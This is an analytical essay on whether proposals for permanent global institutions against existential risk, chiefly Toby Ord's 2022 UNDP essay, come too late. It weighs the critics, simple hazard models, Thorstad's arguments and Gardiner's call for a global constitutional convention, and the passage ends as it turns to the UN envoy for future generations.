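# Acting now or building institutions: are proposals for global institutions too slow for existential risks?

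## What is proposed and what the critics object to

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and climate change first drew attention to such risks, and biotechnology and advanced artificial intelligence have since added to the concern. Some researchers conclude that humanity needs new global institutions to keep these risks low for good. These institutions might take decades to build, and several of the dangers are already present. Critics therefore object that the proposals express a hope but give nobody anything to do in the meantime. Defenders answer that emergencies will keep coming until a lasting body prevents them, and that a world that deals only with the latest emergency will eventually fail.

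In an early and influential definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) called a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this definition is needlessly strict, because it excludes a worldwide disaster that causes mass suffering but leaves survivors. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, keeps Bostrom's threshold. He counts extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody could recover, and a dystopia with no way out. The last of these is a case of lock-in, a state of affairs, good or bad, that has become very hard to reverse. He excludes even a new dark age unless it permanently destroys humanity's potential. Under such a strict definition, an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so societies can't learn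 to manage it the way they usually learn to manage dangers, by suffering them a few times.

Ord's name for the goal is existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It does not require zero risk. *What is existential security*, a forum post that collects and discusses the relevant passages of the book, spells out the condition in terms of the hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per year, given survival so far. The hazard must either keep falling on average or be extremely low and roughly steady, since even a small constant hazard adds up over a long enough time. (Nathan Alexander Sears, writing shortly after Ord's book came out, used the same two words for something else, a framework for security policy with human survival at its centre.)

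### Ord's essay of 2022

Toby Ord, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), sketched an institution to meet this goal in a two-page essay, *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* It appeared in September 2022 in *A New Uncertainty Complex*, the first chapter of the United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) *Human Development Report 2021/2022*. Ord had also written for an earlier report in the series, and said in an FHI notice at the time that the UN engaged a good deal with single risks, such as nuclear and biological ones, but less with existential risk as a whole, which is the subject of the 2022 essay.

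He notes that humanity has survived some 3,000 centuries of natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. He thinks the dangers humanity creates are far more probable and grow with human power, so he finds it unclear whether humanity will last another three centuries. Elsewhere he has put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, a figure that Thorstad (2022) cites beside other estimates in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. This figure is a considered judgement and could not be derived from a record of past catastrophes.

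Ord argues that humanity has two tasks. It must first reduce present risks, such as nuclear war and climate change, which he compares to putting out fires that are already burning. Stopgap measures, which existing governments, firms or other bodies can take at once without a new institution, can achieve much of this. But humanity cannot always be fighting fires, so it must also make institutional changes that keep risk low for good, including risk from technologies that do not exist yet. Ord compares these changes to creating fire brigades and fire-safety codes. This second task calls for a standing institution, a permanent body with its own mandate, staff and rules that outlasts the governments that founded it.

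The second task is needed because a single failure is final. Ord treats humanity's chance of long-term survival as a nonrenewable resource that every year of heightened risk depletes. To show why he fears relying on emergency response, he describes an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis. In October 1962, US warships dropped depth charges as warning shots around the Soviet submarine B-59. Its captain, out of radio contact and unsure whether war had begun, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But B-59 also carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord attributes the outcome to luck.

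The comparison with fire is imperfect. A town's fire brigade puts fires out as well as preventing them, so a standing institution might also speed up the response to the next crisis, and Ord's two tasks are less distinct than the metaphor suggests. Towns also learned how to run brigades and write fire codes from past fires, while an institution for existential risk would have to get its most important decisions right without past existential catastrophes to learn from.

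This is why foresight comes first among the qualities Ord's essay requires of the new body. It would have to identify risks early enough for governments to avoid them or at least prepare. Ord concedes that nobody can answer questions about future dangers with certainty, but he thinks forecasters have made great progress in attaching well-calibrated probabilities to such questions (events given a well-calibrated 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten). He wants the institution to be at the forefront of that work.

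It would also need extremely high trust from the public and elites in many countries at once. Ord tentatively suggests the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model, since it tries to establish the state of scientific opinion neutrally and openly, with input from all nations. The institution would need to be able to coordinate nations as well. Every nation has an interest in avoiding existential catastrophe, but each way of avoiding it burdens some nations more than others, and they will disagree about who should carry those burdens.

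The last requirement is buy-in, the willingness of states and publics to accept an institution and the loss of sovereignty it brings. Ord says buy-in must be strong before the idea can make any progress, and he admits that it is missing. He writes that it may come over "years or decades" as people face up to the danger, but that it could also come faster. Governments formed the United Nations after the Second World War, and new global crises might likewise move the idea of a powerful institution "quickly from unthinkable to inevitable".

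Buy-in must also last, and Ord compares the task to writing a constitution for humanity. A constitution sets the terms on which later generations will act and includes a way to amend them when circumstances change. Ord wants robustness, the capacity of an arrangement to keep working when governments, interests or technology change. He says national constitutions prove that people can build constraints that hold for hundreds of years. They do prove that this is possible, but they don't establish how likely it is. Many constitutions have not lasted, and those that have could rely on the courts and officials of a single state.

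Ord offers all this as a broad outline, without a list of members, a budget, a voting rule, powers of inspection or a date. He does not say what a foreign ministry should do next month. He does put dealing with immediate dangers ahead of building the institution, so he is not advising anyone to wait for it, and he says that humanity needs to do both to survive.

### Two replies

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2022) replied in Vox the same month with *How to stop rolling the dice on the destruction of human civilization*. She accepts the aim. She reasons that a nuclear crisis may end peacefully most of the time, but if one recurs every few decades, the odds of defusing them all get worse, just as a gambler at craps becomes more likely to lose the longer they keep rolling.

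Piper's examples of existential security are more concrete than Ord's. For nuclear weapons, countries might cut their arsenals until even a full exchange could not cause civilisation to collapse, and she notes that they made significant progress towards this after the Cold War. For pandemics, she imagines comfortable protective equipment that stops nearly all infection and a worldwide system for detecting disease early. Neither example obviously needs an authority over every kind of existential risk. The case for a general body rests on dangers that nobody has yet identified. Piper gives one way they could arise, in which highly capable AI speeds up the invention of hazardous technologies while remaining hard to understand itself.

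Piper also explains why states would find such a body hard to accept. Each country wants others not to pursue extremely dangerous research, but doesn't want them to have a say over its own programmes. She suggests that only a supranational authority could overcome this, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency with a far broader remit. Ord instead takes the IPCC and national constitutions as his models. The difference is large, because a government gives up much less to a panel that assesses evidence than to an inspectorate that enters its laboratories. Still, Ord writes of governing existential risks and of sacrifices in sovereignty, so Piper does not exaggerate his proposal by much.

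Piper's main objection is that working out what to do is often the easy part. Experts understood climate change long before governments began to move away from fossil fuels. Experts also warned of a pandemic, but few people listened, and when Covid-19 came, US institutions that were thought to be ready, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, failed. She thinks it would probably take a devastating catastrophe to create enough support for a body with real authority.

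Piper writes that Ord does not speculate about what might bring the change, which is not quite right, since he mentions new global crises. The two are closer on this point than her article implies, though Ord treats a crisis as an opportunity and Piper considers the harm it would do. They differ on how bad the crisis has to be. Ord speaks of "crises and threats", which could include a near miss, while Piper doubts that anything short of disaster would be enough. The history of past agreements provides some evidence on this question. If she is right, the proposal needs an event terrible enough to make governments give up sovereignty but mild enough to leave them able to do so, and nobody can responsibly plan to bring such an event about.

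The Alternative Global, a project that covers and works with social movements and entrepreneurs, raised a different objection in *To face down existential risks like climate change and nuclear war*. It reprinted most of Ord's essay with evident sympathy, then challenged the premise that managing existential risk mainly requires robust global institutions. Its main argument was that political elites, and even international bodies like the IPCC, cannot be expected to produce the legitimacy Ord's institution would need, so trust has to grow upwards from communities.

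*Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, makes a similar objection to the field of existential risk research. Cremer and Kemp ask researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions openly, widen the range of approaches, and democratise the field's judgements. Their paper is not about Ord's institution, but a body that relied on forecasters and experts would face the same problem, because somebody has to decide which risks count and how much safety is worth giving up for other goods.

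Ord asks for trust from the public as well as from elites, so the community-first objection is mostly about where trust begins. It is also the least developed of the objections, because The Alternative Global does not explain how local trust would reach the few governments that control nuclear arsenals, or how long that would take. Starting with communities could delay action or speed it up. If an institution must wait for trust to spread between towns and across borders, it will arrive later than Ord supposes. But people can start community work without anyone's permission, and according to the headline, communities are needed alongside big institutions, not in place of them.

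### Three claims inside one complaint

Neither Piper nor the Alternative Global says humanity should do without lasting protection. The blunter complaint, that proposals like Ord's express a hope but don't help, combines three claims, each of which can be true or false regardless of the others.

One objection is that the lead time exceeds the time available. Lead time runs from the proposal, or from the start of talks, until the arrangement takes effect. For a body founded by treaty, the natural end point is entry into force, the date on which the treaty becomes binding, usually after a set number of ratifications. Governments can bring that date forward by agreeing on a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves binding duties to later protocols. But the duties that would reduce any risk may then come years after the treaty enters into force. Whether an institution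 is fast or slow therefore depends on which end date is used, so that date needs to be stated. Ord's "years or decades" covers only the growth of buy-in. Unless a crisis speeds up the process, drafting, ratification and hiring staff add to that time.

The critics have a fair case that global institutions take a long time to build. Their claims about how much time is left are weaker, because nobody knows. Defenders answer that an institution established late would still offer protection in every year that followed, provided humanity survives until then.

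Another objection is that the proposal names no first step. Whether that is right depends on what the step is meant to lead to. The essay itself contains little on present dangers, but the appendix to Ord's book lists more than fifty recommendations on policy and research. He would raise the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention from $1.4 million to $80 million and give it the power to investigate suspected breaches. He would also require all DNA synthesis to be screened for dangerous pathogens and take American land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert. *Future proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) made further recommendations to the British government on biosecurity, AI, risk management and the funding of research into extreme risks.

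First steps towards the institution are harder to find. Ord's appendix recommends exploring options for new international institutions, "both incremental and revolutionary", and appointing a senior official in each major power to register and respond to existential risks. Before his essay appeared, the UN Secretary-General's report *Our Common Agenda* (September 2021) had also suggested institutions to represent future generations and to manage catastrophic and existential risks, according to *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* (finm and ab, 2021). Defenders can therefore answer that the first steps exist and that a two-page essay was not the place for them. This answer works for stopgap measures but only partly for the institution, because exploring options is still far from founding one.

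The remaining claim is that governments, donors or citizens do less about present dangers because they expect, or would like to expect, that some future institution will take care of them. Defenders answer that people can work on present dangers and future institutions at the same time. *What is existential security* quotes a passage in which Ord proposes devoting some effort to imminent risks and some to the capabilities and institutions that will keep later risks low. But this is a recommendation about how to divide effort, so it cannot refute a claim about how people actually behave. A long lead time doesn't establish the claim either. A very slow proposal may displace nothing if a few scholars work on it while everyone else carries on with the emergency. A much quicker one could do real harm if a government used the promised institution as a reason to put off a measure it could have taken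 that week.

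## What simple risk models say about acting now or building for later

Whether an institution comes too late depends on how long governments take to build it and when the catastrophe would happen. An institution that opens in thirty years can't help with a catastrophe in five, but it could help a great deal with one in sixty. Simple models make this comparison exact and show which assumptions decide the answer, though they can't be used to estimate how dangerous the next decade is.

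### Hazard and cumulative hazard

The cumulative hazard H(s,t) is the sum of the yearly hazards from year s to year t. When each year's hazard is small, the chance of surviving from now until year T is very nearly e^(−H(0,T)). A risk of one in six over a century leaves a survival chance of five in six, so H(0,100) = −ln(5/6), or about 0.182. This is slightly more than one in six because each year's hazard is the risk given that humanity has survived until then.

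Protective measures simply subtract from H. A stopgap measure that cuts the hazard by a share a until year S takes off a·H(0,S). An institution that cuts it by a share b from year D to year T takes off b·H(D,T), but only if governments build it, which has some probability p. When the risks are small, taking a given amount off H raises the chance of survival by about the same proportion. The institution therefore does more in expectation if

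p·b·H(D,T) > a·H(0,S).

Most of the dispute over proposals like Ord's is about the left-hand side. Buy-in affects p, the powers that states hand over affect b, and D is the lead time. Either a or b could be negative, because a badly designed measure can raise the hazard.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative and do not estimate the effect of any real stopgap or institution. The total risk over a century is Ord's one in six. A stopgap halves the annual risk for ten years and then lapses. An institution halves it from year 30 to the end of the century, assuming for now that governments are certain to build it. The table gives the chance of surviving the century.

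| | Hazard spread evenly | Two thirds of the cumulative hazard in the first decade |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Stopgap only | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| Institution only | 88.8% | 85.3% |
| Both | 89.6% | 90.7% |

If the hazard is constant, the institution reduces risk far more than the stopgap, because it halves the hazard for seventy years rather than ten. It would remain the better choice as long as governments had more than a one in seven chance of building it. Bringing the institution forward from year 30 to year 20 would reduce risk exactly as much as the stopgap, because it would also add ten years of halved hazard.

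In the right-hand column, the stopgap does more to reduce the risk because most of the danger has passed before the institution opens. If the rest of the hazard is spread evenly over the other ninety years, the stopgap does better once about 44 per cent of the total falls in the first decade. If p is 0.3, meaning that governments will probably never build the institution, that threshold drops to about 19 per cent, so the stopgap does better even when the danger is only somewhat concentrated in the near future.

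The institution's estimated benefit also depends on T, the number of years counted. It is zero if T is thirty years, and much larger if T is three centuries and the institution lasts.

Ord's own estimates give a rough idea of how existential risk might be distributed over the century. *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, with a median date of 2038. Transformative AI here means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Interpolating between those figures gives it roughly a two in five chance of arriving within a decade. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that *The Precipice* put the risk from unaligned AI this century at about 10 per cent, which is some 60 per cent of the total risk. If all the AI risk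 occurs when transformative AI arrives, and all other risk is spread evenly over the century, about 28 per cent of the century's risk falls in the first decade.

That is between the two flipping points. The stopgap and the institution would be equally good if governments had about an even or somewhat better chance of building the institution, since much of the AI hazard would also fall between years 10 and 30. Ord made these estimates six years apart and for other purposes, so the resulting number deserves little trust. But anyone who accepts his estimates needs a view on p before ranking the stopgap and the institution.

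### Why lasting reductions are worth more

The worked example stops at the end of the century and ignores what survival makes possible afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad takes that into account in *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his 2022 working paper. He starts from a model that Thorstad credited in the earlier version to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r, and a catastrophe means extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1−r, the first two with probability (1−r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

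v[(1−r) + (1−r)² + (1−r)³ + …] = v(1−r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one.

Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1−f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f·r. Survival brings the value of this century, v, and the value of the future after it, v(1−r)/r, which together make v/r. The action is therefore worth

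f·r × v/r = f·v.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. When risk is higher, the same fractional cut removes more of it, but the future it protects is shorter by the same factor. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2 per cent risk adds one point to the chance of a future worth fifty. Both are worth half a century. Removing this century's risk completely would be worth only one century.

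Thorstad uses this result against the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than other good causes. The choice between acting now and building for later depends mainly on how long a reduction in risk lasts. An action that cuts the risk by the fraction f in every century is worth [f/(1−f)]·(v/r). At a 20 per cent risk, halving the risk permanently is worth five centuries, ten times as much as halving it for this century only.

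By the same arithmetic, an institution that permanently halved the risk starting a century from now would be worth four centuries, because humanity would have an 80 per cent chance of surviving until then. This is eight times the value of halving only the present century's risk. The immediate measure would do better only if the delay exceeded ten centuries. But if the institution arrived a century late and lasted only a century, it would be worth 0.4 of a century, less than the 0.5 from acting at once. The case for late institutions therefore depends heavily on how long they would last.

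*High risk, low reward* allows that people might found international institutions to reduce existential risk and that these might last for several centuries. Thorstad argues that this is not enough for astronomical value. Cutting the risk to zero for N centuries is worth only N centuries, and he doubts that institutions founded today will "stand or spawn descendants millions of years hence". This is a strong reply to the claim that founding such an institution matters more than everything else, but a much weaker reply to the claim that an institution which lasts three centuries would do more good than a measure which lapses after ten years.

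Another of Thorstad's arguments gives the defenders some support. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) counts ignoring background risk as one of the mistakes. A measure against one danger is worth less than it seems, because other dangers can still end the future it protects. This applies most strongly to a stopgap aimed at a single threat, so it is a reason to want something broader, though not necessarily one body with authority over every risk.

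### The time of perils

A constant risk per century is a severe assumption. Many people who think the present is very dangerous also think the danger will pass. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Risk stays high for N centuries and then, if humanity survives, drops to a much lower level. An action that cuts only this century's risk by f is then worth

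f·v[1−(1−r)^N] + f·r(1−r)^(N−1)·V_safe,

where V_safe is the value of a future at the lower risk. The part before the plus sign can never exceed f·v. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth, and it can be enormous.

Thorstad calculates the value of a 10 per cent cut in a 20 per cent risk. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01 per cent per century, the cut is worth 160 centuries. If risk falls only to 1 per cent per century, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the perilous period lasts twenty centuries, the cut is worth only three centuries, even if risk later falls to 0.01 per cent. So the hypothesis supports very large values only if the perilous period is short and the safety afterwards is almost complete, which is close to what Ord means by existential security.

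The hypothesis also matters to supporters of stopgaps. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán rebuilds the model in years, lets the risk vary over time, and calls the length of time a reduction lasts its persistence. In one example, the universe lasts 10,000 years, and the yearly risk is 0.2229 per cent for the first century (about one in five in all) and 0.01 per cent after that. A measure that halves the risk for five years then adds about 29 years' worth of present value. If the risk stayed at 0.2229 per cent for ever, the same measure would add 2.5 years' worth. Muñoz Morán assumes that measures take effect immediately, so the model leaves out the lead times that worry the critics.

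The brief measure is worth more than ten times as much in the first case because something later reduces the risk. A standing institution is one thing that could do this. Critics who favour stopgaps can fairly reply that helping people alive today survive the decade is reason enough to act. But if they also claim that stopgaps have great long-run value, they need to explain why the danger will end.

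Thorstad thinks the existing arguments that existential risk will fall are weak. People call the present dangerous because technology has become so powerful. Future technology will be more powerful still, so the risk should rise unless something else lowers it. Ord suggests that humanity may grow wiser by becoming more united and more patient. Thorstad answers that many countries already hold at least 5 per cent of the world's population, so a united humanity would have at most twenty times as much reason to care about extinction as one of those countries has now. He thinks the required fall in risk is orders of magnitude larger than that. He also expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

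A twentyfold increase in the incentive to be safe could reduce the risk by more than a factor of twenty, so the point about unity is less decisive than it seems. For example, if several countries each continue a dangerous programme because they fear the others, they might all stop together even though none would stop alone.

Thorstad has more respect for an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As societies get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety, and risk should rise for a while and then fall. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas most people who fear extinction fear new technology. The result also requires societies to divide their resources in the best possible way, but safety from extinction is a global public good, which each country would rather leave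 others to pay for. This is a sound objection to expecting economic growth alone to bring safety. It counts less against expecting an international institution to reduce risk, because overcoming this problem is the usual reason for wanting one.

Thorstad mentions only in a footnote that advanced AI might end the perils. In the comments on Harris's *Summary* of the paper (2023), a reader called Larks objected that AI is the main reason most people believe the hypothesis. Another reader, titotal, thought the idea of an AI that fixes everything for ever "severely unproven". A third, Wei Dai, suggested that once few new technologies remain to be discovered, a civilisation could build a system of surveillance and defence against all known dangers. He put the chance that some danger has no affordable defence at perhaps 20 per cent. That is a guess about the very distant future, and somebody would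 have to run the system for a very long time.

Someone who doubts the hypothesis may still have to place a high value on reducing risk. If they give only a one in ten chance to the version with two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.01 per cent, they must still value the 10 per cent cut at about sixteen centuries. Better forecasts of risk would not resolve whether a modest probability of a vast benefit should dominate a decision in this way, because that dispute is about decision theory.

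### When to do which kind of work

The models discussed so far do not cover what people should do in the years before either measure takes effect. Ord addressed that question in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), eight years before his essay on institutions. He argues that an hour of the same work can differ in value by a factor of ten or more depending on when someone does it.

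Ord's reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend a decade making AI safer and then learn that a different risk was more pressing, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

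Other kinds of work are also more valuable when done early. One is course-setting, which means finding out which direction an effort should take and turning it that way, since a wrong course wastes more work the longer people follow it. Another is self-improvement, by which Ord means any lasting gain in capacity that needs little upkeep, such as training or political influence. A third is growth, because an hour spent early on bringing others into a cause might produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord thinks work on growth or direction could plausibly have ten times its ordinary value if people do it now. He also mentions serial depth, the fact that some projects have stages which must follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper, but he is least certain about this.

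He concludes that early effort should lean towards course-setting and building capacity, and later effort towards direct work on particular risks. He makes exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns a subject academic respect, or keeps a movement from becoming too abstract to survive. He chose his factors of ten by judgement, without data.

An institution like the one Ord later proposed only partly fits this scheme. Winning buy-in and training forecasters are early work in his sense, because they remain useful whichever danger turns out to matter. Writing detailed inspection rules for a technology not yet invented is direct work, and most of it would probably be wasted. Serial depth is another reason to start soon, because governments must draft a treaty before ratifying it and found a body before staffing it. This reason would hold even if the institution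 opened far too late for the current emergency.

This argument assumes there is enough time for early investments to pay off. In 2014 Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. He concluded that most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away. Much of the argument would fail if the deadline were five years away, because people recruited and trained this year would have little time to contribute, and the danger would be close enough to target with specific work. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, adds that only people working now can reduce near-term risks, while people working later can deal with later ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also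 supports spending more now on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Its model gives this result for spending plans chosen to do well across many possible futures, though it represents research by outsiders poorly.

Ord now plans around a range of dates for transformative AI, with an 80 per cent interval of 3 to 100 years away. He wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but suspects that specialists neglect projects that take five years or longer. He estimates that such a project keeps about 80 per cent of its expected value, because it has only a one in five chance of coming too late. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time.

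The same reasoning counts much more heavily against an institution that takes thirty years to build. Ord's median date for transformative AI is twelve years away, so by his estimate the institution would more likely than not open after it had arrived. The institution might still guard against later dangers, but its value in preparing for the arrival itself would be well under half of what a calculation ignoring the deadline would give. The defenders' best answer is that thirty years is an assumption, which can be checked against records of how long governments actually take. Ord also expects the world to be different if transformative AI arrives later, so approaches that would fail today might work then.

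### What the models leave out

The inequality compares the stopgap and the institution as alternatives, while the last row of the table adds them together. In practice they compete for some of the same diplomats, officials and money. How much this matters again depends on when the hazard falls. If the hazard is spread evenly over time, abandoning the stopgap would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of getting the institution by more than about 14 percentage points. But with two thirds of the hazard in the first decade and a 30 per cent chance of getting the institution, work on the institution would do net harm if it weakened the stopgap from a 50 per cent cut to below about 44 per cent.

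Stopgaps and institutions can also complement each other. Some stopgaps remove danger, as when a government destroys a stockpile, but others mostly postpone it, as a temporary halt to hazardous research may do. Suppose two thirds of the century's hazard falls in the first decade, and a stopgap shifts half of that decade's hazard to some time after year 30. On its own, the stopgap leaves the chance of surviving the century unchanged at 83.3 per cent. With the institution in place to halve the postponed hazard, the chance rises to 88.0 per cent, compared with 85.3 per cent for the institution alone.

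The calculation still holds p fixed, but a stopgap could raise or lower it. A successful temporary agreement might lead governments to trust one another's inspectors, or it might relieve the pressure that would have made them negotiate.

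## Arguments for permanent global institutions, and why they may come too late

The chance that governments will build a lasting institution depends partly on why they have not built one already. In *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2022) attributes this failure to what he calls the tyranny of the contemporary: each generation can take benefits and leave the burdens to later generations, and existing institutions do little to prevent this.

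He explains the problem with an idealised model in which generations don't overlap, each cares only about its own time, and each can affect later generations but not earlier ones. If each generation can do something that benefits it modestly but harms its successors severely, it has no reason to hold back. The harms accumulate, so the fourth generation suffers from what the first three did. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* (2017), he adds that each generation will also do too little of what requires sacrifices now and helps people later, which includes most precautions against distant catastrophes. A generation that inherits severe burdens may even feel entitled, in self-defence, to pass on burdens that would otherwise be inexcusable.

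Real generations overlap, and many people care what happens to their grandchildren. Gardiner considers several reasons why the world might still behave like the model. People may be ruthless or have a shallow idea of their own interests, but he thinks the main reason lies in institutions. Markets, and governments that face an election every three to five years, have no good way to register the concern people do have.

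The remedy depends on which of these is right. If people care but their institutions are oblivious, a new institution could draw on that concern, whereas ruthless people would design ruthless institutions. Gardiner is optimistic that the concern exists but accepts that this is an empirical question. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites a survey in which 23 per cent of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences. That fits Gardiner's view that people have concern their institutions don't use, though agreeing with a survey question requires no sacrifice.

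Day (2024), in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our Global Governance System*, puts more of the blame on human psychology. People favour the present, judge risks by their own experience, can't grasp harm to very large numbers of people, and wait for a scientific consensus that may take decades. They also rush from one crisis to the next. Delegates to a new institution would have the same habits, so its rules would have to counteract them.

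Gardiner's tyranny of the contemporary fits climate change better than it fits some other existential risks. Much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on people not yet born. A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster could kill the people who took the risk, so a generation that neglects these dangers is not simply leaving the harm to later generations. The tyranny of the contemporary can therefore explain only part of that neglect. Ignorance, and the hope that some other country will deal with the danger, may explain the rest.

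### A convention modelled on Philadelphia

Gardiner first set out his remedy in *A Call for a Global Constitutional Convention Focused on Future Generations* (2014). He proposes a temporary representative body like the one that drafted the United States Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787. Ord later compared his own institution to a constitution of this kind. Gardiner's convention would recommend changes to existing institutions and the creation of new ones, most of them permanent, but would not govern anything itself.

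Gardiner proposes guidelines for the convention but leaves most of the details open. Under these guidelines, it should consider a very broad range of global problems that affect later generations. People expected to live in different periods should have separate representatives, over a span of at least centuries and probably millennia. The convention and other major institutions should be accountable to one another, and it should be highly likely to recommend something adequate to the task. Gardiner denies that he is calling for world government, since the convention could divide powers among several bodies, as federal states do. He responds to the charge that it would be undemocratic by arguing that the present system already thwarts what people want for the future.

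He also expects more modest plans to lead to a similar institution. If every country gave its parliament an extra chamber to represent future generations, the chambers would have to send delegates to a global forum to deal with global threats, and that forum would closely resemble his convention. He calls this the replication challenge. It is a good reason to think that national reforms need coordinating, but it does not show that the delegates would need a mandate covering everything, because they could deal with one danger at a time.

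Critics object that none of this could happen in time. Gardiner answers that the convention is not mainly meant to solve any single problem, so it would be worth holding even if it came too late for climate change. He adds that people can pursue it while supporting the existing climate talks. By 2016, when he was writing, those talks had gone on for more than twenty years, with results he thought inadequate. He also disputes that a convention must be slow. The Philadelphia convention took a few months, and the new constitution was in force within a few years.

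Philadelphia is a weak precedent, though. The delegates came from a handful of states that already belonged to a confederation and wanted to repair it. A global convention would have to satisfy nearly two hundred states that share no government, and some of them keep nuclear weapons to deter one another.

Gardiner replies to those who call the proposal naive that the fall of the Berlin Wall, the peaceful end of apartheid and the election of a black US president all came far sooner than mainstream opinion thought possible. These cases show that judgements of political feasibility can be badly wrong. But he chose only surprises that happened, and a fair test would also count the proposals that people called unrealistic and that failed.

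Gardiner (2019), in *Motivating (or Baby-Stepping Toward) a Global Constitutional Convention for Future Generation*, argues that critics who prefer an alternative to a convention must also answer complaints about naivety, urgency and the threat to democratic values. He had earlier made a similar point about geoengineering, large technological interventions in the climate that some people promote as a back-up in case negotiations fail. If the world needs a back-up, he argues, a convention has at least as good a claim to that role, and is arguably more achievable than technologies that do not yet exist on the necessary scale.

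Judging the convention and its rivals by the same standard is fair when the rival is another treaty, because both need many governments to agree. It is much less reasonable when the rival is something one government can do alone, such as taking its own missiles off hair-trigger alert. Showing that the rivals are also too slow doesn't show that the convention is fast enough.

As a small first step, Gardiner asks concerned individuals, community groups, governments and international organisations to call for a global convention, which they could do tomorrow. But a call reduces no risk by itself, and it might do harm in ways Gardiner describes in his own account of climate politics. He warns of "shadow solutions", which give an illusion of progress and draw attention away from more effective action, and of politicians who keep pushing deadlines beyond their own time in office. A call for a convention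 could become a shadow solution itself, or give politicians another way to delay.

### Karnein's threshold

The philosopher Anja Karnein also wants reform on behalf of future generations, but a narrower kind. In the passages Gardiner quotes, she worries that bodies with open-ended mandates will lose focus, or will give too much power to present people's ideas of what future people want. She thinks it is fairly clear which policies could do permanent and devastating damage, so she finds institutions with specified goals more promising. In her view, future generations can look after the rest of their interests themselves.

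Karnein therefore sets a high threshold. She sees no need for special institutions to protect later generations unless a policy permanently forces them to spend most of their creative energies on avoiding a disaster that earlier generations caused.

Gardiner doubts that the worst dangers are so easy to identify. Scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer largely by luck. Climate change had drawn political attention by the mid-1960s, but was not studied thoroughly until much later. Extensive research on existential risk is recent, and may not grow as fast as the risks. On bias, he replies that every institution can be biased and that checks and balances can help. Present people can also overturn an institution that treats them badly, which future people cannot do.

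Gardiner also thinks the threshold permits too much. It seems to allow one generation to condemn the next to repeated lockdowns of two or three months, with short breaks between them, because the burden would not be permanent. His main counterexample is a squandering generation that inherits a thriving society it could maintain with very little sacrifice. Instead, it consumes the wealth, ruins the environment and leaves its successors much poorer, while carefully stopping just short of Karnein's threshold. Gardiner finds this outrageous, and argues that the squanderers betray both their successors and the people who built what they inherited.

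The example is a persuasive objection to Karnein's threshold as a general account of what people owe their descendants. It matters less for existential risk, because the squanderers' descendants are neither extinct nor beyond recovery. The kind of institution Ord wants would leave the squanderers alone. Karnein's threshold would also have to be extended to extinction, because read literally it protects people who inherit a terrible world, and after an extinction nobody inherits anything. With that change, it comes fairly close to Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe.

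The remaining dispute is whether anyone can list the dangers in advance. If Karnein is right, governments could give each danger to a body with a fixed task, and they might agree on such bodies sooner. If Gardiner is right, somebody has to keep looking for dangers that are not on the list, but whoever does so needn't have the power to act on them. A permanent panel like the IPCC, free to investigate any danger but able only to report its findings, would satisfy Gardiner's concern.

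### What the United Nations has set up

In 2022 Gardiner called a proposed UN high commissioner or special envoy for future generations woefully inadequate, though perhaps of some use in the meantime. The UN has since tried to create the envoy, and its experience gives some idea of how long it takes to set up even a weak institution.

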